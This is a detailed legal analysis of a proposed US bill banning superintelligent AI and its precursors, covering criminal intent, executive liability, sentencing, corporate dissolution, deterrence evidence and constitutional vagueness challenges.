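*Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned doctors convicted of prescribing opioids outside normal medical practice. Federal law forbids people to distribute such drugs "except as authorized". The Court held that once a defendant produces evidence of authorisation, the government must prove that the defendant knew or intended that the conduct was unauthorised. *Ruan* would matter most under the charter system. If a company reasonably but wrongly believed that its charter covered a training run, a prosecutor might have to prove that the company had consciously disregarded a substantial risk that the charter did not cover it. The case would be less useful to someone accused of building superintelligence, because no charter could authorise that.

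None of these cases settles what happens when the accused knows every relevant fact but disagrees about whether the facts meet a definition. Two laboratory directors with identical test results might both know that their models beat most professionals, but not the best people alive, in most domains. One believes this "exceeds" human performance, and the other sincerely believes it does not. If knowing the facts is enough for guilt, both are guilty once a court adopts the first director's interpretation. If the accused must also have been aware that the system might meet the definition, the second director may have a defence.

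The closest precedent, *Hamling v. United States* (1974), favours the prosecution. The Supreme Court held that to convict someone of mailing obscene material, prosecutors had to prove that the person knew its contents and general character, but not that they knew it was legally obscene. Obscenity, like superiority to humans, is partly a matter of judgement. A court that followed *Hamling* would consider what the directors knew about their models, but not how they interpreted the word "exceeds".

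Recklessness also weakens the second director's defence, because a director who has read the bill and followed the debate over its meaning knows that a court might adopt the broader interpretation. That director could be easier to convict than one who never considered the possibility, although careful study would also help to show that any risk taken was reasonable.

### Could executives be guilty because of their position?

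The responsible corporate officer doctrine allows courts to convict some executives of violations they neither committed nor knew about. It began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company that bought drugs from manufacturers and relabelled them. The company shipped some adulterated and misbranded products, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction although he had no personal part in the shipments.

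The Court explained the doctrine more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to use it. It accepted, though, that an executive could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to do so.

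A prosecutor could try to apply the doctrine to AI, since an executive controls whether a company trains a dangerous model just as Park controlled how his company stored food. But the food and drug law in these two cases created a misdemeanour that required no proof of a guilty mind, while S. 5493 reportedly requires recklessness and carries a far heavier penalty. In *Staples*, the Supreme Court treated a heavy penalty as a reason to require proof of a guilty mind, and a court would probably refuse to waive the bill's recklessness requirement for executives.

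A federal appeals court rejected a similar shortcut in *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.* (1991). The law punished people who knowingly transported hazardous waste to a site that had no permit. The trial judge had told the jury it could convict a company president based on his position and his knowledge of earlier violations. The appeals court overturned his conviction because the government still had to prove that he knew about the shipments he was charged over. An executive's position can make it more likely that he or she received warnings, but it doesn't prove it.

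Congress can expressly make executives criminally liable. The Clean Water Act includes "any responsible corporate officer" in its definition of a person for criminal penalties. If S. 5493 does something similar for policymakers, it could prevent a dispute over whether they took part in the prohibited act. The prosecutor would still have to prove recklessness unless the text clearly provided otherwise.

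A compliance programme would be important evidence in such a case. On 3 December 2026, the Justice Department announced guidance that federal prosecutors will use to assess these programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence*. Officials highlighted controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring of their impact and independent testing. "Super Intelligence" here probably means AI in general, not the systems that S. 5493 would ban. In September, Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported.

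An executive who followed this advice could argue that the company took risks seriously. But monitoring and tests also produce warnings, and a prosecutor could use an ignored one to prove that the executive knew of the danger.

### A chief executive and an ambiguous evaluation

Suppose a chief executive must decide whether to train a new model. The company's current model completes 45 per cent of a set of AI research projects without human help, or 70 per cent if engineers may restart it when it gets stuck. The evaluation team writes in a memo that there is about a one in four chance that the next model could run the whole research process. The chief executive reads the memo and approves the training. The finished model completes nearly all the projects.

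The act and who was responsible for it are fairly easy to prove. The chief executive did not write the code, but "develop" naturally covers leading and approving the project. Federal law also punishes people who help or direct others to commit a crime, though a prosecutor would then have to prove intent. If the department had approved the plan, that would not make the model legal, but it could help to show that the risk had seemed reasonable.

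Whether the bill covers the system depends on the meaning of "automate". Even the current model is probably illegal under a broad reading. Under a narrow reading, the prosecutor would have to prove that the new model can complete the test projects and can also choose worthwhile problems and judge results outside them.

The memo is strong evidence that the chief executive knew of the risk. A prosecutor could also use a company's public promise to pause, like those the sponsors cited in September, to show that its leaders understood the danger. The defence would do better to argue that a one-in-four chance was justifiable, perhaps because the company had isolated the model and planned to remove the ability if it appeared.

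If the evaluation team never sent the memo, the chief executive might be only negligent, which would not be enough to convict. A chief executive who told the team not to put bad news in writing would be in a much worse position, because courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. If the new model was worse at research than expected, there might be no banned system and therefore no completed offence, even though the chief executive had taken the same risk. Nor would it be an attempt, unless the chief executive had intended to create the trait.

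### A doctoral student who automates experiments

A doctoral student connects a commercial language model to a university's computers and builds agents that propose small machine-learning experiments, run them overnight and summarise the results. The agents run 200 experiments a week, while the student could run ten. The student describes the system in a thesis chapter about automating machine-learning research.

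The student has developed and deployed the system, and is plainly a person under the bill. Whether the student possesses the system is less certain, because the student has the program that coordinates the agents, but the language model it uses stays on the model developer's servers. The computing threshold does not protect the student from this ban, and no reported exemption covers universities.

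The student's state of mind is barely in dispute, because the student knows exactly what the agents do and has written a chapter about it, so the case depends almost entirely on the definition. The agents fully automate one stage of some research and make that stage twenty times faster. If running experiments used to take 40 per cent of the student's time, the whole project becomes only about 1.6 times faster, or 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/20). The student's best argument is that the agents neither automate the "process" of AI research and development nor accelerate it "greatly". A prosecutor could point to the word "automate" and to the chapter.

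Most prosecutors would have higher priorities than charging this student, but their discretion does not change the elements of the offence. A university's lawyers would still have to advise the student on what the law prohibits.

### An investor and a cloud provider

A venture capital fund puts $50 million into a start-up that wants its AI to design better AI. Eighteen months later, the start-up's system can do so with hardly any human help. The fund financed the company, but if the start-up spent the money on a different product, the fund could argue that it did not finance this system.

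The fund's guilt would depend mostly on what it knew when it paid. At the start, it might reasonably have regarded the plan as an ambitious sales pitch, since start-ups often promise things they don't deliver. But if it pays a second instalment after the founders report that the AI now designs and runs most of their experiments, it does so aware of a much greater risk. If it learns of the success only after its last payment, it has not recklessly funded the system, because the required state of mind must exist at the time of the act.

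The same reasoning protects most ordinary shareholders. Someone who buys existing shares in a technology company on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company, so the purchase is probably not "funding".

If the start-up rents its computers from a cloud provider, the provider would not normally be funding the system, because the start-up pays the provider. It might be if it gave the start-up free computing time in exchange for shares. The model's files are on the provider's machines, but if the start-up has encrypted them and controls access, the provider probably doesn't possess the model, any more than a bank possesses the jewellery in a customer's safe-deposit box.

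The prosecutor could instead charge the provider with aiding the start-up. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this requires intent to help with the crime and advance knowledge of the facts that make it one. Intent would be very hard to prove against a company that sells computing power to anyone who pays. The first question is therefore whether "fund" or "possess" covers what the provider did, because if either does, the prosecutor would only have to prove recklessness.

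The provider would be easier to prosecute under the pause, because it may not know what a model can do but would notice a customer renting enough advanced chips to cross the computing threshold.

### A person who keeps downloaded open weights

Some companies publish their models' parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run the models. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a large open-weight model in 2026, tries it for a weekend and leaves it on an old hard drive. Congress then passes S. 5493. A year later, researchers release a free program that turns the same model into an agent capable of breaking into company networks.

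The hobbyist possesses the weights and is a person under the bill. It is less clear whether the weights alone have the hacking trait. They contain most of the necessary skill, but they cannot hack while stored on a disconnected drive, and the hobbyist has never downloaded the program that would let the model act as an agent. A court might acquit if it considered only the files, but it might find that the hobbyist had a banned system if it considered what the model could do with freely available tools.

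Even then, the state-of-mind requirement would protect a hobbyist who had heard nothing about the discovery. This is close to *Staples*, because the owner does not know that a seemingly lawful item has a forbidden ability. But keeping the files after reading the researchers' announcement or receiving a warning from the new department would be good evidence of recklessness, so the case could depend on whether the hobbyist had read either message.

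The hobbyist might object that the download was legal at the time. The Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, including those that punish acts that were legal when committed. If S. 5493 made it a crime to have downloaded the model in 2026, it would violate that rule. A ban on possession, however, would punish keeping the files after the law took effect, which is new conduct.

The Supreme Court accepted this distinction in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925). A Georgia man had lawfully bought liquor for his own use before the state banned its possession, and a sheriff later seized it. The Court found no retroactive punishment, because the law penalised him for continuing to possess the liquor, not for buying it. By the same reasoning, prosecutors could not charge a company for training a model before S. 5493 became law, but they could charge it for keeping or deploying the model afterwards. Emails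 the company's executives wrote before the law took effect could still be evidence of what they knew later.

The owner must have a chance to get rid of a banned model. Under the Model Penal Code, possession counts as an act only if the person knowingly obtained the thing or was aware of having it for long enough to get rid of it. The hobbyist knowingly obtained the weights, so that rule would give no extra time, and the September summary contains no grace period. A federal rule of December 2018 banned bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2024 for a different reason. A similar period would suit AI models well because a laboratory may have to find copies and backups in several data centres, even though a hobbyist can delete a file in a minute.

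## Twenty years in prison and the dissolution of companies

In their one-page summary, Sanders and Casar set the penalty for individuals at "not more than 20 years in prison". This is a maximum, so a judge could impose any shorter term or no prison at all. Congress uses "not less than" to set a minimum sentence, and no account of the bill mentions a minimum.

The twenty-year maximum applies to each count. If a jury convicted a laboratory director on three counts, for developing, possessing and deploying the same model, the theoretical maximum would be sixty years. But the federal sentencing guidelines usually recommend that the sentences run at the same time, unless the longest one is shorter than the total punishment the guidelines recommend.

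### Which violations carry which penalty

The summary sets the same maximum penalty for breaking the pause as for breaking the ban. Someone who trained a harmless model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations during the pause would face the same twenty-year maximum as someone who built a superintelligence. The introduced bill may match penalties more closely to the severity of the offense, as the phrase "in some cases" in Cappelletti's report implies. A lighter penalty would make sense for breaching a condition of a charter, but press accounts of the introduced text describe no lower tier, fine or civil penalty.

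Courts could impose fines even if the bill never mentioned them. A general federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571, allows fines of up to $250,000 for an individual convicted of a felony and $500,000 for an organisation. If the crime produced a profit or caused someone a financial loss, the court can instead impose a fine of up to twice the profit or loss. A company that made a $2 billion profit from a banned model could therefore be fined up to $4 billion, though under *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) a jury would have to find the facts that raised the maximum. The government can collect civil penalties, by contrast, only if Congress has authorised them for the violation in question.

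### How a judge would choose a sentence

Federal law sorts felonies into classes by their maximum prison term. Under 18 U.S.C. 3559, a crime with a twenty-year maximum is a Class C felony unless Congress says otherwise.

| Maximum prison term | Class | Can the judge choose probation? | Usual limit on supervised release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | A | No | 5 years |
| 25 years or more | B | No | 5 years |
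| 10 years to less than 25 | C | Yes | 3 years |
| 5 years to less than 10 | D | Yes | 3 years |
| More than 1 year but less than 5 | E | Yes | 1 year |

Probation is served instead of prison, and supervised release is served after it. Both impose conditions, such as reporting to an officer, and a person who breaks them can go to prison. The felony class matters to the doctoral student who automated some experiments, because a judge who thought the violation trivial could order probation. The judge could not do so if the sponsors had chosen a maximum of 25 years.

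The judge would next consult the guidelines of the US Sentencing Commission. These give each type of crime an offence level, which goes up or down for facts such as the defendant's role. A table converts the final level and the defendant's criminal record into a sentencing range in months. Since *United States v. Booker* (2005), judges must consider this range but do not have to follow it.

A newly created crime has no sentencing guideline. Under section 2X5.1 of the guidelines, the judge must use the one for the most similar crime, and that choice could easily affect the sentence more than anything the defendant did. The guideline for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons normally starts at level 28, which means 78 to 97 months for a first offender. It rises to level 42, or thirty years to life, if the defendant meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country, though S. 5493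 would cap the sentence for one count at twenty years. The guideline for violations of food and drug regulations starts at level 6, which means zero to six months for a first offender.

Prosecutors would presumably argue for the weapons guideline. It is a fairly good fit for a system that could disempower humanity, but a poor one for a poker program or a company that trained a slightly too large model during the pause. In those cases, the defence could argue that the crime was more like selling an unapproved drug.

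If the judge found no guideline similar enough, the general factors in 18 U.S.C. 3553(a) would govern the sentence. They include the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's history, the need to deter others and protect the public, and the sentences that similar defendants received. The judge must consider these factors even when a guideline does apply, and the sentence must be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve the law's purposes. Under these factors, a judge could sentence an executive who wanted to build a banned system more harshly than one who recklessly ignored a warning, although both would face the same maximum under the bill.

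Two judges could give very different sentences for the same conduct, at least until appeals courts had heard some cases. The Sentencing Commission could prevent much of this disparity by writing a guideline for the new crime, and Congress often orders it to do so. A good guideline would distinguish offenses involving superintelligence from those involving the precursor characteristics, and both from violations of the pause.

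### An illustration, from conviction to release

Suppose a jury convicts a research director of recklessly developing a model that can automate AI research, and the director has no criminal record. The judge applies the weapons guideline and starts at level 28. The judge adds two levels because the director used specialised skills to commit the crime, then subtracts two under a reduction for certain first offenders. The level is still 28, so the range is 78 to 97 months, and the judge chooses 84 months, or seven years.

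Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed since November 1987, so no board could release the director early. But prisoners who behave well can earn up to 54 days of credit for each year of their sentence. This could shorten a seven-year sentence by up to 378 days, to just under six years.

The First Step Act of 2018 lets many prisoners earn further credit through work and education programmes. This could bring the director's release forward by up to another year, to just under five years into the sentence. The director might serve some of that time in a halfway house or at home. Up to three years of supervised release would follow.

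If the director had pleaded guilty early, as most federal defendants do, the offense level would probably have fallen by three, giving a range of 57 to 71 months. If the judge had used the food and drug guideline instead, the director might well have received probation. Someone sentenced to the full twenty years could earn 1,080 days of good-conduct credit and would then serve about seventeen years, not counting any First Step Act credit.

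A prison sentence can fall far below the statutory maximum. In 2022, a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, on four counts of defrauding investors, each with a maximum of twenty years. The judge sentenced her to eleven years and three months out of a possible eighty years.

### Does the penalty resemble those for nuclear weapons?

Sanders and Casar describe their maximum as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". This is wrong for the crime of developing a nuclear weapon, which has a minimum sentence five years longer than the 20-year maximum for one count under S. 5493. Federal law prohibits knowingly taking part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without government authority (42 U.S.C. 2122), and the sentence is 25 years to life (42 U.S.C. 2272(b)).

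The comparison is accurate for a different crime, covered by 18 U.S.C. 832(a). A person who willfully takes part in a nuclear weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power", or knowingly gives it material support, can receive up to twenty years in prison. The sponsors' phrase "related to" is loose enough to include this law, but most readers would take it to mean building a bomb, and Gizmodo described the bill's penalties as "on par with the illegal development of nuclear weapons".

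| Law | What it forbids | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272(b) | Developing or possessing an atomic weapon | 25 years to life |
| 42 U.S.C. 2077, 2131 and 2272(a) | Handling nuclear material or running a reactor without permission | Up to 10 years in ordinary cases |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme | Up to 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(c) | Developing or possessing a radiological weapon | Any term, up to life |
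| 18 U.S.C. 175(a) | Developing or possessing a biological agent as a weapon | Any term, up to life |
| 18 U.S.C. 175c | Making or possessing smallpox virus without authority | 25 years to life |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 and 229A | Developing or possessing a chemical weapon | Any term of years, or more if someone dies |
| S. 5493, as reported | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned AI system | Up to 20 years |

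If superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors believe, twenty years is lenient by the standards of nuclear law. But the bill is harsher than nuclear law on violations of the pause. The nearest nuclear equivalent is running a reactor without a licence, since the government allows reactors once an operator has permission. That crime normally carries at most ten years, half the maximum in the sponsors' summary.

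The First Step Act denies its credits for work and education to people convicted of atomic, biological or chemical weapons crimes. People convicted of the new AI crimes could still earn these credits unless Congress added those crimes to the list.

Harsh penalties for atomic weapons crimes have not always led to long prison terms. In 2010 prosecutors charged Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, with conspiring to help develop a bomb for Venezuela. His supposed Venezuelan contact was an undercover FBI agent. Mascheroni pleaded guilty in 2013 to other charges, mostly for passing on secret weapons data, and a judge sentenced him to five years. Prosecutors can avoid a mandatory minimum by dropping the charge that carries it.

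### How precisely weapons laws define the forbidden object

Gizmodo's writer thought Sanders wanted superintelligence to be "as radioactive as enriched uranium". But uranium enrichment can be measured, and two competent laboratories testing the same sample will get nearly the same answer. Federal law defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose main purpose is to serve as, or help develop, a weapon, a prototype or a test device. People may dispute a device's purpose, but hardly ever whether it releases energy by splitting or fusing atoms. In S. 5493, only the threshold of 10^25 operations can be measured comparably well.

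Biological weapons law relies more on purpose. Many laboratories grow dangerous bacteria to develop vaccines, so section 175(a) punishes people who keep such agents "for use as a weapon". A separate provision, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers agents of a type or quantity that research or another peaceful purpose cannot reasonably justify. S. 5493, as reported, has no equivalent to either rule. A model intended to cure cancer could still be banned if it can also automate AI research.

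Congress tried to be more precise in the smallpox law. The law covers viruses that can cause human smallpox and any derivative that contains more than 85 per cent of the smallpox virus's gene sequence. Biologists soon pointed out that related viruses, including the one in the smallpox vaccine, are genetically very similar to the smallpox virus. In 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended that Congress repeal the law, partly because scientists could read the definition in several ways. In 2008 the Justice Department issued an opinion that interpreted the definition narrowly. Even an exact percentage can cause trouble if it measures the wrong thing, and so could a benchmark score used to define superintelligence.

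The chemical weapons law is the least precise of the group. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, which would include many household products. The law makes an exception for peaceful purposes. Even so, federal prosecutors used it against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and Bond was sentenced to six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Congress had not made clear that the law, which implements a weapons treaty, should cover such a local crime.

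Bond's case should worry AI developers more than the cases of the many terrorists rightly imprisoned under these laws. Prosecutors applied a broad definition, written for armies and terrorists, to a domestic quarrel, and Bond needed years of appeals to defeat them. A developer charged over a minor precursor characteristic might also have to fight for years in court.

### The "corporate death penalty"

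According to the summary, companies would be subject to "the corporate death penalty". Ganglani, a software writer who blogs about AI, says this means judicial dissolution, in which a court orders a company to close permanently. Ganglani calls it the maximum sanction, so courts could presumably impose something milder.

Federal judges cannot normally sentence a company to dissolution. Under 18 U.S.C. 3551, they can order a fine, probation or both. If a company operated mainly for a criminal purpose, the sentencing guidelines recommend a fine large enough to take all its net assets, which is the closest they come to dissolution. An AI company that mostly sells lawful products would not fit that description, so S. 5493 would need to give courts the power to dissolve it.

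The federal racketeering law, passed in 1970 to fight organised crime, already lets the Attorney General ask a court to dissolve an enterprise, provided the court protects "the rights of innocent persons". The Attorney General would be the obvious official to bring such cases under S. 5493 too, although it is unclear from press accounts who could. If the bill also gave this right to private parties, a company's competitors could sue to have it dissolved.

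The standard of proof for dissolving a company depends on whether dissolution follows a criminal conviction or comes from a civil lawsuit. In a civil suit, the government usually has to show only that its case is more likely true than not, so a court could close a company on evidence too weak to convict any of its executives.

### A federal order and a state corporation

Most American companies are formed under state law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers. S. 5493 would instead have a federal court dissolve a state-chartered corporation.

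Congress can probably authorise federal courts to dissolve state-chartered companies, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. A court could order a company to stop trading, pay its debts and file dissolution papers in Delaware, without cancelling the state charter itself. If the directors refused, Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure would let the court appoint someone else to perform the required act at the company's expense.

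The Supreme Court approved a related remedy in *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. United States* (1911). The company controlled most of the country's oil refining through subsidiaries, and the Court ordered it to give up its shares in them. New Jersey did not revoke its charter, and the company survives today as part of ExxonMobil. Antitrust courts often used the word "dissolution" for such orders, which divided a business without ending it.

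The AI charter in S. 5493 is separate from a company's state charter. Revoking the AI charter would stop a company from building advanced AI but let it sell other products, whereas dissolution would end all of its business. Similarly, federal regulators have been able to terminate a national bank's charter after a money laundering conviction since 1992. For most violations, revoking the AI charter would be the more sensible penalty because it would stop only the dangerous activity.

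Dissolution would be harder to apply to large corporate groups. Google DeepMind is a British company owned by Alphabet, the American parent of Google. If it built a banned model in London, an American court could not dissolve it directly. The court could in principle dissolve Alphabet, but that would also close Google Search and Gmail, which billions of people use. Dissolving a small American subsidiary might achieve almost nothing, because the parent could set up another.

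### What would happen to the models, staff and assets

A court that dissolved an AI company would probably appoint a receiver to sell its buildings, chips and lawful software, pay its creditors and give anything left to the shareholders. Shareholders who had no say in the company's research might lose most of their investment, but those of a solvent company could recover a great deal of money unless the court first imposed a large fine.

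The receiver could not sell a banned model, because its buyer would be committing a crime. The receiver would need permission to hold the model, and somebody would have to guard it, until the new department had supervised its destruction or the removal of its dangerous abilities. A company that is losing its staff and closing its offices is easier to steal from than one operating normally.

Dissolution would stop a company more effectively than it would stop a line of research, because the employees who lost their jobs would keep their knowledge. Unless a court or the bill barred them, the best researchers could join a competitor within weeks and continue similar work.

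Dissolution is also hard to reverse on appeal. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 28,000 American employees when prosecutors charged it with obstruction of justice in 2002 for shredding documents in the Enron scandal. Clients began leaving before the trial, and after its conviction the firm gave up its licences to audit public companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had been wrong, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. A court that ordered dissolution under S. 5493 should at least delay it until the appeals are finished, and bar the company from using the disputed model in the meantime.

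The Andersen case may exaggerate the danger of an ordinary conviction. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff examined publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. This is useful evidence about the effects of fines and probation, but it is little evidence about dissolution, which is intended to close a company.

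### Can companies simply pay the fines?

Ganglani argues that a fine is only a cost to a large company, while twenty years in prison is "a deterrent aimed at a specific person's life". He compares S. 5493 with the EU's AI Act, whose fines reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Those figures apply to practices the EU bans. For companies that provide general-purpose models, which are closer to the subject of S. 5493, the maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent.

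A simple calculation supports part of the argument. Let G be what a company expects to gain from breaking the law, F the fine, and p the chance that it has to pay. If the company cares only about money and keeps its gains, it will obey when

p × F > G

Suppose a company has a turnover of $50 billion and expects a banned model to earn it $20 billion. A fine of 7 per cent of turnover would be $3.5 billion, so breaking the law would be profitable even if the company were certain to pay. The American rule that allows fines of twice the gain would raise the maximum to $40 billion, and the company would then obey if the chance of paying that amount exceeded one half. Fines this large can therefore deter companies, but only if the government catches most violators and can prove how much they gained.

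There is some evidence that people treat fines as prices. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, and late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. This result doesn't show that a company would ignore a fine of several billion dollars, though Facebook's share price rose in July 2019 on news that it would pay $5 billion over privacy violations.

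Executives cannot pass a prison term on to shareholders, so personal liability solves the problem Ganglani describes. But twenty years may not deter much better than five. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the evidence by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concluded that raising the chance of getting caught deters people considerably more than lengthening an already long sentence. Most of that research concerns street crime, and executives may weigh risks more carefully than street criminals do. Still, spending more on inspectors would probably deter more than raising the maximum sentence.

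Prosecutors may also avoid very severe penalties because of the wider damage they would cause. In 2012 HSBC admitted that its poor controls had let drug traffickers launder money through the bank. The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution in return for $1.9 billion, and a later congressional investigation found that senior officials had worried about the effect of a prosecution on the financial system. If prosecutors were similarly reluctant to close a leading AI company, the threat of dissolution would deter start-ups more than the firms the sponsors have in mind.

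### Cautious staff, candid tests and work abroad

Some people might leave an AI laboratory rather than risk prison. The best evidence comes from company boards. *Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors?* (Naaraayanan and Nielsen, 2021) found that a legal change in India made people less willing to serve as directors by increasing their personal liability.

The more worrying claim is that careful people would leave first and reckless ones would run the laboratories. This is plausible, because people who worry about risk will also worry about prison, but there seems to be no good evidence for it. Personal liability could also help a cautious engineer who stays, because "We could go to prison for this" is a much stronger argument in a meeting than "I am not comfortable with this".

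Evidence from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 suggests that liability can make whole companies more careful. The act introduced prison terms of up to twenty years for executives who willfully certify false financial reports, along with many new accounting rules. *Sarbanes-Oxley and corporate risk-taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) found that American companies then took fewer risks than similar British and Canadian ones, including by investing less in research. We can't tell how much of this came from the threat of prison. The ban's sponsors might welcome similar caution in frontier AI development, but it would be a loss if companies also abandoned lawful medical research.

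The fear that punishment would discourage candid evaluation has stronger support, at least from aviation. In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting of air traffic mistakes and protected people who reported from punishment. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Denmark also made reporting compulsory, so the protection cannot explain the whole increase. But controllers probably would not have reported so many mistakes if each report could have led to prosecution.

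If Congress wanted candid reports from AI companies, it would need to offer them similar protection, on condition that they stopped using the model. The protection should not extend to a company that had built the dangerous ability on purpose.

Whether AI research would move abroad is the hardest of these effects to predict. Stem-cell research offers a partial comparison. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated in *Growing Stem Cells* that American output in the field then fell 35 to 40 per cent below its expected level. Most of the shortfall occurred by 2003, and the later recovery came partly from American scientists working with foreign partners.

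Prison is a much stronger threat than a loss of funding, which suggests a larger effect. But moving abroad would be harder for an AI company than for a biologist, who needs a laboratory and some cells. The company could move its researchers far more easily than its computers, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre and tens of thousands of advanced chips. American export controls already restrict where those chips can go, and the sponsors' summary proposes using such controls against superintelligence abroad.

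The law on atomic weapons applies to conduct "inside or outside of the United States", including the acts of Americans abroad. Courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. If S. 5493 has no similar clause, an American executive could avoid the twenty-year penalty by doing the banned work at a foreign laboratory.

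## The argument that the definitions are unconstitutionally vague

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away anyone's liberty "without due process of law". For more than a century, the Supreme Court has held that a criminal law can violate this guarantee by being too vague. A developer facing charges under S. 5493 would almost certainly raise the point, and the argument would run roughly as follows:

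1. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, and must limit the discretion of the officials who enforce it.
2. The key terms of S. 5493 have no agreed measure.
3. Many existing AI systems fit at least one reasonable reading of those terms.
4. Prosecutors would therefore choose for themselves which developers to charge, so the terms are void for vagueness.

Critics of the bill have made different parts of this argument. In Reason, Del Schlangen argues that current models already have traits the bill bans, which is most of premise 3. He also objects that the bill seems to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection has little to do with vagueness. The law bans private possession of the smallpox virus because of what the virus could do, and people still know roughly what the ban covers.

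The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) supports premise 2, although it criticises a different proposal. It notes that recursive self-improvement, loss of control and even the ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons "lack agreed evaluation methods". The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) comes close to premise 4 when it warns that the new agency would have broad powers to enforce "what it deems compliant AI development". However, the article was written two weeks before the bill had a text, and its concern was with regulators, not prosecutors.

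Most of The Patriot Post's article argues that the ban is bad policy, as does Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Their worries about China and lost medical research would apply equally to a precise ban. A supporter of the ban could accept the whole vagueness argument and simply want Congress to redraft the definitions.

### Notice and discretion

The Supreme Court gave the classic statement of the notice rule in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). Oklahoma had made it a crime for contractors on public works to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". The Court held the law void because employers "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Wages for the same work varied, and the law did not specify which wage was the current rate or how far the locality extended. The human-comparison test in S. 5493 has a very similar gap,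 since human performance also varies.

In later cases, the Court put more weight on the discretion that vague laws give to those who enforce them. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), it struck down a Florida ordinance against "rogues and vagabonds", "common night walkers" and people who strolled about without a lawful purpose. Police had used the ordinance to arrest, for "prowling by auto", two Black men and two white women riding together in a car. It covered so much innocent behaviour that the police could arrest almost anyone they disliked.

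*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a California law that required people loitering or wandering on the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when the police asked for it. Police detained or arrested Edward Lawson, a Black man, about fifteen times under the law in less than two years, but he was convicted only once. The Court said that guidelines for enforcement mattered even more than notice, and that without them each officer decided what counted as credible.

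A Chicago ordinance let police order people to move on if they stood around "with no apparent purpose" in the company of a suspected gang member. In three years, officers issued more than 89,000 such orders and made more than 42,000 arrests. The police department's internal rules limited enforcement to certain officers and areas, but the Supreme Court still struck the ordinance down in *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999). A promise by the Justice Department to use S. 5493 only against the most dangerous systems would probably not keep a court from striking down a vague definition either.

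These cases establish premise 1, but three of the four are about police officers making quick decisions on the street. A prosecutor seeking to charge an AI company would spend months with experts and need a grand jury to agree. In *Papachristou*, the Court said that laws regulating business deserve more leeway. Whether S. 5493 deserves that leeway depends on how its terms compare with terms that courts have accepted or rejected in other laws.

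### "Serious potential risk" and "could lead to"

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is probably the most useful precedent for the critics. Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, which normally carried at most ten years in prison. The Armed Career Criminal Act raised the sentence to at least fifteen years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

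The act listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives as violent felonies. It also included any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. Prosecutors said possessing the shotgun qualified, and the lower courts agreed.

The Supreme Court struck down this additional clause. Its earlier decisions required judges to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and estimate the risk in it, rather than look at what the defendant had done. But judges had no way to know whether the ordinary burglar breaks into an occupied home at night or an empty one by day. The clause also left unclear how much risk was enough, and the four listed crimes gave little guidance because they differed so much. The Court had already tried four times to interpret the clause without producing a rule that lower courts could apply consistently.

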